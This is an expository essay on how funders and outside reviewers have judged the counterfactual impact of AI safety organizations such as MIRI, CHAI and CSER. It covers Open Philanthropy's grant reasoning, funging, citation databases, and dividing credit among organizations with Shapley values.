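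MIRI chose five papers or results from its main research programme, which studied the mathematics of reliable reasoning by AI systems. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from eight academics and four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 further hours trying to understand the research.

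The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' view by comparing the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

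MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions. If MIRI was right, the reviews could not be used to tell good work from bad. But any group whose research failed to impress outsiders could make the same argument, and Open Philanthropy could not find a compelling alternative test.

Even so, Open Philanthropy decided that granting $500,000 was better than granting nothing. Some of its reasons were about the baseline. It expected MIRI to attract new people to AI safety without generally drawing them away from places where they would do more good, such as top AI labs. It admitted that its belief that labs were the better place rested mainly on intuition. It also thought that MIRI was less likely than most other research groups to get money from traditional sources, so if a donor undervalued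 MIRI, others might not correct the mistake.

Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers also generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support in recognition of its early work on value alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals match human values. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Payments like these have marginal impact only if they change what people do next, for example by encouraging others to cooperate with reviews.

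Open Philanthropy also considered a possible harm, since it believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It did not quantify this harm, the number of new researchers MIRI would attract, or the chance that MIRI's research would prove valuable. It thought one could argue for any amount between zero and $1.5 million a year, and it chose $500,000 because that figure would best signal its attitude, not as an estimate of MIRI's impact.

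Open Philanthropy changed its judgement within about a year. In 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was that one outstanding machine learning researcher had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction", an early version of which was among the five results. Open Philanthropy also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly, because it had made more grants in AI safety by then. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is hits-based reasoning, and one reviewer's opinion was enough to change its result. Neither reason concerned what MIRI would have done without the larger grant.

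### The 2016 grant to CHAI

Open Philanthropy gave CHAI $5,555,550 over five years, far more than it gave MIRI that year, and described a different baseline. MIRI would have continued without its grant, but Open Philanthropy understood that Stuart Russell would not announce a new centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide much in the near future. This was plausible because the field was so small. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and FHI each had an annual budget of about $1 million in August 2015, and the one large recent gift was $10 million from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for grants to researchers.

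Russell would still have done some of the research without Open Philanthropy's grant. He had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. The Leverhulme money was presumably his share of the grant that created LCFI, so LCFI was helping to pay for AI safety research at Berkeley before CHAI existed. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* records that Open Philanthropy had also made a grant to FLI's program, so some of Russell's FLI money may have come from Open Philanthropy.

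Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, nearly as much per year as Open Philanthropy gave. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the decision because it was months away and competition for such grants was fierce. It did not publish an estimate of his chances. If he had, hypothetically, a 20% chance, then there was the same chance that the centre would have opened without Open Philanthropy's grant, perhaps a year later.

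Open Philanthropy was less specific about the expected benefits than about the baseline. It hoped that a centre would lead more researchers to work on AI safety, let existing ones spend more time on it and establish the subject firmly within machine learning. It did not estimate how many researchers or how much time, and it did not describe a paper-by-paper review like the one for MIRI. Its case relied on Russell's standing and priorities, and on its impression that successful efforts to build fields very commonly included new academic centres.

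Open Philanthropy recorded one forecast, a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one relevant technical adviser. This is a clear test of whether CHAI became established, but it can't show how much less safety research there would have been without it.

Open Philanthropy published short explanations for its later grants. It gave $250,000 for engineers to work with CHAI because conversations with professors and students suggested that more engineering help would speed up the research. It also renewed the original grant with $11,955,246 over five years, which it said would let CHAI expand its research and student training. By then, CHAI's existence did not depend on the renewal, so the baseline used for the founding grant no longer applied.

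The argument about academic centres might apply to CSER or LCFI as well as to CHAI. Open Philanthropy's interest in the risks it cared most about would favour CSER or LCFI only so far as their work addressed those risks. The lack of a grant does not show that Open Philanthropy judged either centre unfavourably. A centre may not have applied, may already have had enough money, or may have received money from another donor on Open Philanthropy's advice, which the public database would generally not show.

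### How accurate the forecasts were

The CHAI forecast was one of many. Open Philanthropy staff began making such forecasts in early 2016 so that they could later check their accuracy, according to *Internal Forecasts*. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, usually about what a grantee would achieve by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 that staff had marked true or false.

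Events happened about as often as the staff had predicted. The main exception was predictions made with over 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, though there were just eight. Staff were less good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, having spent only seconds or minutes on most of the predictions.

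The same people usually made and scored the predictions, and another 487 were overdue for scoring, so the true record could be somewhat better or worse. Hits-based giving relies most on small probabilities, which are also the hardest to check. Predictions in the lowest group, with an average confidence of 6%, came true 12% of the time. If a grant's chance of great success were also twice the estimate, its expected value would double. However, most of the predictions were about events less than three years away, while a hit may take decades.

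None of Prieto's example predictions is about what would happen without a grant. An investigator could therefore get every prediction right and still fund work that others would have paid for. A funder could also test its estimates of what would happen without a grant by making predictions about the applicants it turns down. For example, it might give a 30% chance that a rejected group will raise the money elsewhere within a year, then check whether it did.

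### Leverage and funging

A grant can lead other donors to give money they would otherwise have spent elsewhere, which grantmakers call leverage. It can also lead them to give less because the grant has already met the need, which is called funging, from "fungible". GiveWell accounts for funging when it estimates cost-effectiveness. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "How we work, #1"* gives a 50% chance that Zambia's government would have scaled up a program in one year without support from the charity Evidence Action.

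The same 50% can show how the adjustments work, with every other number invented. A funder pays $1 million for a program worth 100 units of value. There is a 50% chance that the government would have paid for it otherwise. Thanks to the grant, the government can spend its $1 million on something else, worth 40 units. The grant's marginal impact is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 units.

A funder would claim all 100 units if it ignored funging, but only 50 if it forgot that the government still has its money.

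Now suppose that the grant also persuades a second donor to add $500,000, which does 50 units of good in the program but would have done 30 elsewhere. This leverage adds 20 units (50 − 30), for a total of 90. Attracting money helps only to the extent that the money does more good than it would have done otherwise, though organizations like to boast about the amount they have attracted.

For AI safety groups, the 40 and the 30 are harder to estimate than the 50%. A government that doesn't have to pay for one health program may well pay for another. It is less clear what an individual donor to MIRI would do if Open Philanthropy covered MIRI's whole budget. The donor might give to another technical group or spend the money on himself.

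### Paying only part of the budget

This is one reason it matters what share of a budget a large funder pays. From 2017, Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Larks, who has compared AI safety organizations for donors, put Open Philanthropy's share at 50% or 60% in some cases and criticised the practice. CHAI's first grant was also partial. It came to about $1.1 million a year, while Russell thought CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

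In 2016, Open Philanthropy explained its partial funding of MIRI by saying that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to endorse it so strongly as to meet all its needs. Limiting a grant this way is reasonable as a signal, but it is an odd way to decide how much research to fund. The funder should keep paying for more researchers at MIRI as long as each would do more good than the next-best grant, whatever share of the budget it already covers. Partial funding makes more sense if other donors will pay the rest. MIRI expected them to, and its growth plans depended on that money.

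The difference a smaller donor's gift makes depends mainly on how the large funder reacts to it. Suppose she gives $10,000 to a group. If the large funder always pays half of whatever the group spends, her gift draws in another $10,000. If it always fills the remaining gap, it gives $10,000 less, and she has in effect contributed to its next-best grant. If it gives a fixed sum, the group has $10,000 more. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI were fixed sums, at least until the next renewal, when it could take other donors' gifts into account.

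### Two funders waiting for each other

When two large funders are interested in the same project, the baseline for each depends on what the other will do. Suppose a project is worth 100 units, each funder's next-best grant is worth 60, and each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will fund the project. Each funder's grant would then be decisive in only 20% of cases, so each might value its grant at 20 units and decline. If both decline, nobody funds the project, although both consider it better than what they fund instead.

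The mistake is to ignore what the other funder will do with the money it saves. If that money would also do 60 units of good, paying is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 units, so each funder should pay. But if one funder thinks the other's next-best grant is worth only 30 units, paying is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 units, and it still has a reason to wait. So the problem is worst between funders who agree about a project but disagree about most other things.

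Comments on a 2024 post by Open Philanthropy describe a case where one funder's money replaced another's. One commenter passed on an anonymous applicant's account of an AI safety project that received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) while discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then offered enough to cover the project's lower budget, minus the $200,000. The commenter first claimed that Open Philanthropy had cut a grant it had already promised, but later withdrew the claim. The applicant found the offer roughly understandable but thought it was unfair to SFF, which had in effect paid for something Open Philanthropy would have funded, leaving Open Philanthropy with $200,000 more for its own priorities. The applicant also regretted not making it clearer that the SFF money was not all for the same work.

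An Open Philanthropy staff member said that once Open Philanthropy has agreed to fund something, it generally should not reduce its grant by the full amount another funder contributes. The researcher Neel Nanda saw nothing wrong with such a reduction in his own case, because he was seeking a salary for a fixed period and had no use for more money. He also pointed out that extra money can do harm if it makes a project grow too fast.

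Oliver Habryka, who has recommended grants for SFF, described a compromise in the same discussion. If one funder wants a project to have $100,000 and the other wants it to have $300,000, each pays half of its own figure, and the project gets $50,000 + $150,000 = $200,000. Neither can leave the whole cost to the other unless it claims to see no value in the project. But either can save money by understating its figure, so the rule requires some trust.

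The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and mostly supports individuals and smaller projects that its donors would struggle to find themselves. These applicants often have few other sources of money, so if the fund turned them down, other funders may be less likely to step in than they would be for an established centre. But a funder has much less past work to judge them by.

### What Coefficient Giving reports about its AI grants

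Coefficient Giving uses different methods for health programs, where it can measure outcomes, and for research and advocacy, where results are harder to quantify. It describes all the resulting estimates as inexact. For AI, its public reports mainly describe what grantees have done. Berger reported in 2025 that Coefficient Giving had spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do, and that the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them. Use by governments is better evidence of a grant's effect than publication. But OpenAI and Anthropic had their own reasons to test their models, so some of those tests might have existed without the grants.

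Open Philanthropy has been fairly modest about its role in some large events. In the 2024 post, it said its funding had played a "(sometimes modest) role" in important developments of 2023, and that its grantees had contributed to the UK's AI Safety Summit and the US executive order on AI, among other things. These statements are about contribution, so they could be true even if the summit would have gone ahead without any of the grantees.

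Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) makes a bolder case for its early grants to build the field. Its main example is MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. When Coefficient Giving first gave it $250,000 in 2019, MATS was a side project of some Stanford students, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

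Some MATS alumni in AI safety would have entered the field anyway. MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and those it accepts are probably among the keenest and most able. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a useful comparison, as in the NIH study. If, hypothetically, 60% of them also went into AI safety, MATS would have brought far fewer than 80% of its alumni into the field, though it might still have made them better researchers. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of what had influenced people's careers provides another kind of evidence.

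Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and it simplified its approval process to move faster. In the letter, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and supports work that seems useful in many possible futures.

As more outside donors join, Coefficient Giving also has to consider funging among its own supporters. If a donor adds $1 million to its AI work, for example, Good Ventures might give $1 million less. Berger wrote in 2025 that Coefficient Giving did not yet have clear principles for such cases, beyond being open with donors about the risk and any safeguards.

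In its 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving also questions how far a funder should concentrate on the next dollar. It reports that many of its best grants went to organizations it had helped create, sometimes by recruiting the founder. Once such an organization existed, it was so far above its funding bar that the decision to fund it was easy. If the baseline starts on the day of that decision, it already includes the organization and its founder, so the estimate of the grant's effect leaves out most of what the funder's staff contributed. With an earlier baseline, the estimate would include their work, but the evaluator would then have to subtract the value of whatever the founder would have been doing instead.

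## How outside reviewers have compared the organizations

Funders can interview staff and read unpublished plans before they decide, but ordinary donors mostly have to rely on what the organizations make public. Between 2016 and 2021, a few people tried to compare the organizations for these donors. They read papers, collected budgets, counted citations and sorted researchers. This work described what actually happened. Measuring counterfactual impact also requires estimating what would have happened without each organization, which the reviewers did only occasionally.

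### Papers against budgets

Larks, who has a background in institutional investment, reviewed AI safety organizations every year from 2016 to 2021, rather like an analyst comparing companies. He asked the organizations about their finances, read many of the year's papers and wrote a short verdict on those that seemed most relevant to risks from AI. He used no scores or formula. He weighed each organization's research against the money it spent, and said this comparison should give a sense of its average cost-effectiveness.

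His 2020 review shows how much the comparison depends on the weighing. The last column gives the number of publications that he discussed in a separate paragraph.

| Organization | Latest annual spending | Planned for the next year | Publications discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | £854,000 (2019–20) | £1.2 million | 10 |
| CHAI | $1.65 million (2020) | $2.2 million | 10 |
| MIRI | $7.5 million (2020) | $6.5 million | 3 |

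Larks did not conclude that CSER was the best value, although its publications cost the least, at about £85,000 each, compared with $165,000 for CHAI and $2.5 million for MIRI. Those figures count every publication equally, but MIRI's three were forum posts that he found insightful, while one of CSER's ten was a reply to a critic of another of the ten. He also warned that his survey understated CHAI's output more than any other organization's, because CHAI published so much that he could only sample it.

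So the comparison depends almost entirely on how good each paper is, and two readers could disagree about that even if they agreed on the facts. Larks acknowledged that he had not generally checked the proofs and that, as a non-expert, he found papers written in words easier to evaluate than technical ones, although he thought the technical ones were much more valuable.

MIRI was especially hard to judge because it kept most of its research secret. Larks saw no way to tell whether such an organization was doing something important or slacking off, and he gave MIRI little credit for work he couldn't read. Shortly after his 2020 review, MIRI announced that the main line of research it had pursued since 2017 was not making much progress. His caution looks right in this case, though he would also have given MIRI little credit if the secret research had gone well.

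Larks reviewed CSER's AI research and told his readers that he had left most of its work on other risks unread, but the spending figure was for the whole centre. In an invented example, a centre with a broad mandate spends £1 million a year, £400,000 of it on AI, and produces AI research worth 20 units. A technical group spends £1 million, all of it on AI, and produces 40 units. The group is twice as cost-effective when judged on total spending, but the centre does better when judged on AI spending alone, with 50 units per million pounds to the group's 40. The comparison based on AI spending is more useful to a donor who can restrict a gift to the centre's AI work, while the one based on total spending is more useful to a donor whose gift would be spread over everything the centre does.

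In 2020, Larks wrote that he had been quite harsh on CSER in the past because much of its work did not seem very relevant to him, but that its productivity and focus now seemed much better. A year later he was less favourable. His impression was that many of CSER's researchers were not really focused on the long-term future, although he thought its paper on competition law and cooperation between AI companies was excellent.

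Some of CSER's improvement may have been a transfer from LCFI. In 2020 CSER recruited Jess Whittlestone, who in Larks's opinion had produced some of LCFI's best work. A review organized by centre would show CSER getting better and LCFI getting worse, but the move's net effect on the world was only what she could do at CSER and not at LCFI, plus or minus the effect of whatever LCFI did with the vacancy. By the end of 2021 she was leaving for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, which could then show the same gain.

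### Where another donation would help

Larks came closest to asking about marginal impact when he decided where to give his own money. He published each decision in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. In 2020, he thought an increasing share of the best work was happening in places unlikely to benefit from extra donations, such as FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Google owned DeepMind, Microsoft was investing a billion dollars in OpenAI, and FHI seemed to need talent more than money.

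A donor who simply backed the organizations with the best research on average in 2020 would have tried to give where an additional gift would have changed very little. Larks instead chose CHAI for a significant donation because, among the organizations doing first-class technical research, it could most credibly use more money. He passed over MIRI, although he thought it had good people and a good record, because he was unwilling to fund a large organization for many years without tangible evidence.

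To judge how urgently an organization needed money, Larks divided its cash and pledges by its budget for the coming year. CHAI had enough for about 1.8 years at the end of 2020 and 6.2 years at the end of 2021, presumably in large part because Open Philanthropy renewed its grant. MIRI went from about two years to about five after some large donations in cryptocurrency. The case for giving either of them the next $10,000 became much weaker over those twelve months, regardless of any change in their research.

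In 2021 Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund instead. Many of the organizations he thought did the best research were for-profit companies or already had strong finances, and others disclosed too little for him to evaluate them. By then he also had many conflicts of interest, including some he could not disclose, and he asked readers not to treat his choice as a recommendation.

Reserves are a rough guide to marginal impact at best. CSER's money came in separate grants that would run out at different times between 2021 and 2024, so one post could be about to lose its funding while another was funded for years. Reserves also don't show whether a large funder would fill a funding gap if other donors didn't.

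Larks considered fungibility when he reviewed the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which hires engineers and assistants for university groups, including CSER, CHAI and FHI. Donors could restrict a gift to one of these groups, but he guessed that BERI might offset close to 100% of a small donor's gift by spending less of its other money on that group. A gift for CSER would then in effect go to BERI as a whole.

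Larks seldom asked what would have happened without a particular piece of research. He did so for an FHI guide to the impact statements that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had begun to require. He liked that FHI had filled a gap with the article everyone would find when they searched for help, and called it "counterfactually valuable", which implies that researchers would otherwise have found worse advice or none. But he did not say how long it would have taken somebody else to write a similar guide. He also thought MIRI's mathematical work was harder to replace than applied research, but he did not adjust any organization's results to reflect this.

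### Counting papers and citations

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), compiled for donors, relied on counting much more than Larks's reviews did. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The core of the database is about 360 papers, books and reports that 17 organizations with some focus on safety produced between 2016 and 2020. The database also includes about 570 other items, such as blog posts and older papers, that are not part of the comparison of organizations.

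The two efforts weren't independent. Larks used the database to find papers for his 2020 review and gave its compilers feedback, and Riedel commented at length on a draft of the review. If the database lacked a paper, Larks was more likely to miss it.

Riedel and Deibel divided the research into two kinds. Technical safety is about how to design and understand AI systems, and includes the mathematics of decision-making that MIRI worked on. "Meta" safety covers forecasting, governance, policy and strategy. The division is useful because the huge field of machine learning has many people who might cite a technical paper, so a single citation ranking would probably have put the governance researchers at the bottom whatever the quality of their work.

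Larks reported that FHI was far ahead in citations for meta safety, followed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an independent group that spent only $300,000 in 2020. He put both CSER and LCFI third. For technical safety citations, he put CHAI second and both MIRI and OpenAI third. He didn't name the leader, but it was probably DeepMind. Riedel and Deibel named CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors by number of technical papers. MIRI's absence from that group is unsurprising, since its only 2020 papers in the database were ones it had first released years earlier.

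The database divided each paper and its citations equally among the organizations involved. For example, researchers from FHI and CSER wrote a 2020 paper on warning signs of transformative AI. The database's rule would give each institute half of it, whereas Larks listed it under FHI, the first author's institute. An organization that funded the research could also receive a share if the paper acknowledged the funding. Riedel and Deibel knew that the true contributions were rarely equal but had no practical way to measure them.

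Neither rule accounts for what would have happened without one of the partners. If the FHI author would have written the paper alone, CSER had almost no effect on whether it was written. If she needed her CSER colleague, both institutes were necessary, and giving each half the credit understates their counterfactual impact.

Riedel and Deibel said that citations measure how much people discuss a paper and are a poor guide to its importance. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, before the cut-off, so FHI led the meta ranking without any citations to its most famous book. CSER's work on other risks doesn't count, and workshops and advice to officials count only if they resulted in a paper.

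The changes in the database between 2019 and 2020 are weak evidence about replaceability. The 17 organizations' technical papers fell from 73 to 50 while papers from everyone else rose from 19 to 32, a pattern that resembles outsiders moving into a field after the death of an eminent scientist. But Riedel and Deibel had not tried to cover other organizations comprehensively, they expected to be missing papers from 2020, and the pandemic may have disrupted research. They had no convincing explanation for the drop, and it discouraged them from comparing how each organization's output had changed over time.

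### Papers that would exist anyway

The database's inclusion rules do contain one counterfactual test, which excludes papers that would probably have been written even if nobody had been concerned about the safety of transformative AI. The compilers needed a rule like this because far too many machine learning papers are relevant to safety to include them all. They could not just look for a mention of transformative AI, since some researchers avoid the subject for fear of seeming strange.

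Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, questioned how the database's inclusion criteria had been applied. The database included a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks on making image classifiers robust but left out another from the same year that had four times as many citations. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that the first paper had co-authors at DeepMind. He said he was biased, since he had worked with some of the young researchers he thought the database overlooked.

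Riedel replied that the missing paper was good work but borderline, because he thought it would still have appeared if nobody had done research for the sake of transformative AI safety. Steinhardt disagreed. He accepted that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but thought it unreasonable to require a paper to be harder to replace than that. He added that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail the same test. Riedel, who had no technical expertise in the field, agreed that he would drop many of DeepMind's.

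The three years are a case of acceleration. In the simple model used earlier, where a result is worth an invented 10 units a year for 30 years, getting it three years sooner is worth 30 of the 300 units. Under a rule that either includes a paper or leaves it out, the paper is credited with all 300 units or none. Neither figure is close to 30, and the choice between them depends on a layman's guess about what machine learning researchers would have done.

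The test also uses the wrong counterfactual for comparing organizations. It compares the actual world with one where nobody is concerned about transformative AI, in which CHAI, MIRI and DeepMind's safety team would all lose their reason to do this work. A donor to CHAI wants to know what would happen if only CHAI were missing. Suppose CHAI publishes a method that nobody outside AI safety would have thought of, but that DeepMind's safety team was two months from finishing. The paper passes the test, although CHAI only made the method available two months sooner. Conversely, a broad-mandate centre's paper on regulating ordinary software might fail the test because it has nothing to do with transformative AI, although its author would never have written it without a job at the centre.

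Steinhardt raised a subtler difficulty with work on verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a neural network will behave as intended within certain limits. He said two early papers had shown promising ways forward, and many academics then joined in. He suspected that if a small team at MIRI had worked on verification and attracted no interest, the database would have included its papers. The successful papers looked like ordinary machine learning because so many people had followed them. Riedel answered that the hypothetical MIRI papers should be left out too. That would make the rule more consistent, but it would still penalize researchers for persuading their field to join them.

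The compilers' search method also biases the database. They asked the safety organizations for lists of papers and checked the references of review articles, which made independent researchers and PhD students harder to find. Some of these people might take over a centre's work if it closed, so the database is least complete for the researchers an evaluator most needs to know about when judging replaceability.

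### Sorting CSER's researchers

In 2021, the researcher Nuño Sempere published short evaluations of several organizations concerned with the long-term future. For CSER, he looked at the staff instead of the papers. He classed about 5 researchers as "aligned" and 14 as "unaligned or unproductive", and was uncertain about 4. "Aligned" here roughly means that a researcher shares the evaluator's concern with the long-term future; it doesn't refer to AI alignment. By his count, about a fifth of the researchers clearly deserved support from a donor with that concern.

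Sempere called this method "almost unfairly subjective". It was quick, and Larks had a similar impression of CSER, though two people with similar priorities could easily share the same blind spots. The last category is the most troublesome because it groups researchers who might produce excellent work on, for example, climate risk with researchers who might produce nothing. A donor who cares about every threat to civilization would want to fund only the first group, and the figure of 14 doesn't show how many researchers were in each.

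Even if Sempere classified every researcher correctly, the count measures how well CSER's staff matched one evaluator's priorities, not what would have been lost without CSER. The aligned researchers were perhaps the most likely to have worked on existential risk anyway, at FHI or elsewhere. A centre might make more difference to a climate scientist who would never have considered the subject without it, even if her work still looks mostly unaligned. Similarly, a centre could raise its share of aligned staff by hiring from other safety groups, yet add very little to the field.

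The proportions are also a poor guide to what the next grant would fund. Suppose a hypothetical centre has 20 researchers, 15 of whom work on environmental risks with money restricted to that purpose. A donor who pays for a new AI safety post gets a full post, even though only 25% of the existing staff work on subjects he cares about. That percentage would matter only if his money went into a shared budget, or if colleagues with other interests made the new researcher less productive.

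Sempere's entry on a UK parliamentary group concerned with future generations, unlike the one on CSER, described what the world might have looked like without the group. This gave the evaluation a counterfactual baseline, though an uncertain one. The baseline was probably easier to write than one for CSER would have been. A parliamentary group tries to influence one legislature, so an evaluator can take a particular inquiry or proposal and ask whether another member would have pressed for it. CSER works on many subjects and for many audiences, so an evaluator would have to ask that question dozens of times. Still, the parliamentary entry shows that a short evaluation had room for a counterfactual, and that the CSER entry addressed a different question.

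### From public reviews to funds

The 2021 review was the last in Larks's series. In it, he explained that as the field grew, he was spending more of his time collecting information and less analysing it, and he hoped to find a research assistant for the next review. Riedel and Deibel had also asked for help, from graduate students with enough technical knowledge to judge borderline papers.

Reviewers also found it hard to stay independent. Larks noted that Open Philanthropy was such a dominant funder that almost everyone capable of evaluating it had received its money or might want to. In 2020 he could list his own few connections, such as a past fellowship at MIRI, but in 2021 he told readers to assume he might be conflicted about every organization he reviewed.

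Donors were already shifting much of the comparison to funds that choose grantees on their behalf. The Long-Term Future Fund granted about $1.5 million in 2020 and nearly $5 million in 2021, by Larks's estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which combines the views of several evaluators by a set procedure, gave away about $19.4 million in its two rounds of 2021. Coefficient Giving opened its funds to outside donors in 2025, which gave them another way to delegate the comparison.

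The organizations themselves seemed to favour this arrangement. In 2021, Larks asked the people he contacted which organization, other than their own, they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund was the most common answer by a wide margin. Some of them may have hoped for a grant from it, but he thought that prospect was too small to explain the result. This kind of question is also more useful to a donor than a review of past papers, because it asks people who know the field where the next donation would do the most good.

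Donors who use a fund usually see less of the reasoning than Larks's readers did. In 2021 he complained that the Long-Term Future Fund's website was around 55 grants and $3.5 million out of date, and that the fund had started letting applicants stay anonymous. If a fund publishes only its grants, outsiders can see which organizations it preferred but not what it expected to happen without the money.

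A fund, however, can draw on the applications it rejected, which reviewers of published work don't see. Larks looked at some that the Long-Term Future Fund had narrowly rejected in the spring of 2021 and found several decent projects he would have been happy to fund. A slightly larger fund would have paid for roughly those projects, so they are better evidence of a donation's marginal impact than any ranking of CSER, CHAI and MIRI by their past papers.

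## Rules for dividing credit among several organizations

Riedel and Deibel divided credit for each paper equally among the organizations behind it, while Larks listed each paper under the first author's institute. Either rule is easy to apply to a paper because it lists its authors, but no such list exists for a field-wide shift, meaning a change in what a whole research or policy community believes or does. The contributing organizations may also have done very different things, so an equal split is hard to justify.

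### Why counterfactual impacts do not add up

In a hypothetical case, three organizations were each necessary for a shift worth 90 units. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of 90, and the three impacts add up to 270, three times what the shift was worth.

Now suppose any one of the three would have been enough, just as either briefing was enough for the minister in the earlier example. This is overdetermination, and each organization's counterfactual impact is zero. The sum is also zero, although the world would have lost 90 units if all three had been absent.

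All of these figures are correct, but adding them is a mistake. Each compares the actual world with a baseline in which one organization is missing and the others are still there. Three organizations have three different baselines, so the differences need not add up to the value of the shift.

The same mistake can affect cost-effectiveness figures. In *Shapley values*, Sempere imagines that saving a life requires a charity to do the work, an evaluator to research the charity, a philosopher to popularize it and a donor. Each spends $5,000. Each can truthfully claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000. Their separate reports would badly mislead a funder that paid for all four.

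Overdetermination misleads in the opposite direction, for harm as well as good. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage. Judged by counterfactual impact alone, none of the ten did any harm, because the other nine would have released the model anyway.

An evaluator might try dividing each counterfactual impact by the number of organizations. With three organizations, this reduces a total of 270 to 90, but if all three impacts are zero, they remain zero.

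### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a more general rule in the early 1950s. Imagine that the organizations come into existence one at a time, in a random order, and that each gets credit for the value it adds when it joins. An organization's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

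n is the number of organizations, and the sum covers every set S of organizations that leaves out organization i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of organizations in S, and v(S) is the value those organizations would produce without the rest. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the value i adds when it joins them.

Shapley's is the only rule that meets all of the following conditions:

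- **Efficiency.** The credits add up to the value that all the organizations produce together.
- **Symmetry.** Two organizations that would add the same amount to any combination of the others get equal credit.
- **Null player.** An organization that adds nothing to any combination gets no credit.
- **Additivity.** An evaluator who divides the credit for two outcomes separately, then adds up each organization's shares, gets the same result as one who divides the credit for both outcomes together.

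Efficiency and symmetry give each of the three organizations 30 units, whether the shift needed all of them or any one would have been enough. The shares now add up to the right total in both cases, but the Shapley value no longer distinguishes an indispensable organization from a redundant one. A donor deciding whether to let one of them close would want to know whether it is indispensable.

The rule is more informative when the organizations play different roles. In another invented case, a shift worth 90 units needs a book that sets out the argument and at least one of two convening bodies, A and B, to bring people together to discuss it. There are six possible orders:

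| Order of joining | Who completes the shift |
|---|---|
| Book, A, B | A |
| Book, B, A | B |
| A, Book, B | Book |
| A, B, Book | Book |
| B, Book, A | Book |
| B, A, Book | Book |

The book completes the shift in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 4/6 × 90 = 60 units. A and B each complete it in one order, so each gets 15 units.

The counterfactual impact is 90 for the book and zero for each convening body, because either body could have held the meetings without the other. These figures also add up to 90, so a correct total does not prove that the division is sensible. Treating them as shares of credit would imply that the meetings contributed nothing, even though the shift would not have happened without them.

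### When one convening body becomes two centres

Suppose B is really two centres, either of which could have held the meetings alone, and the evaluator lists them separately. The book now completes the shift unless it joins first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its credit rises to 3/4 × 90 = 67.5 units. The three convening bodies split the remaining 22.5 units equally and get 7.5 each. A loses half its credit only because the evaluator lists B as two organizations instead of one.

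The result is different again if the two centres could only have held the meetings together, perhaps because one had the contacts and the other had the staff:

| How the evaluator counts B | Book | A | B in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Two centres, either one enough | 67.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Two centres, both needed | 52.5 | 22.5 | 15 |

A's credit can triple depending on how the evaluator groups the others involved. Its counterfactual impact is zero in every row, because removing A leaves the same people and meetings under any grouping.

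It is unclear whether CSER and LCFI should count as one organization or two when dividing credit. They have separate names, directors and grants, but they belong to one university, have shared an institute since 2023 and have some history in common. An evaluator who treats "Cambridge" as a single participant could give a different share to FHI or CHAI than one who lists both centres. Evaluators should calculate the shares both ways and distrust any ranking that changes.

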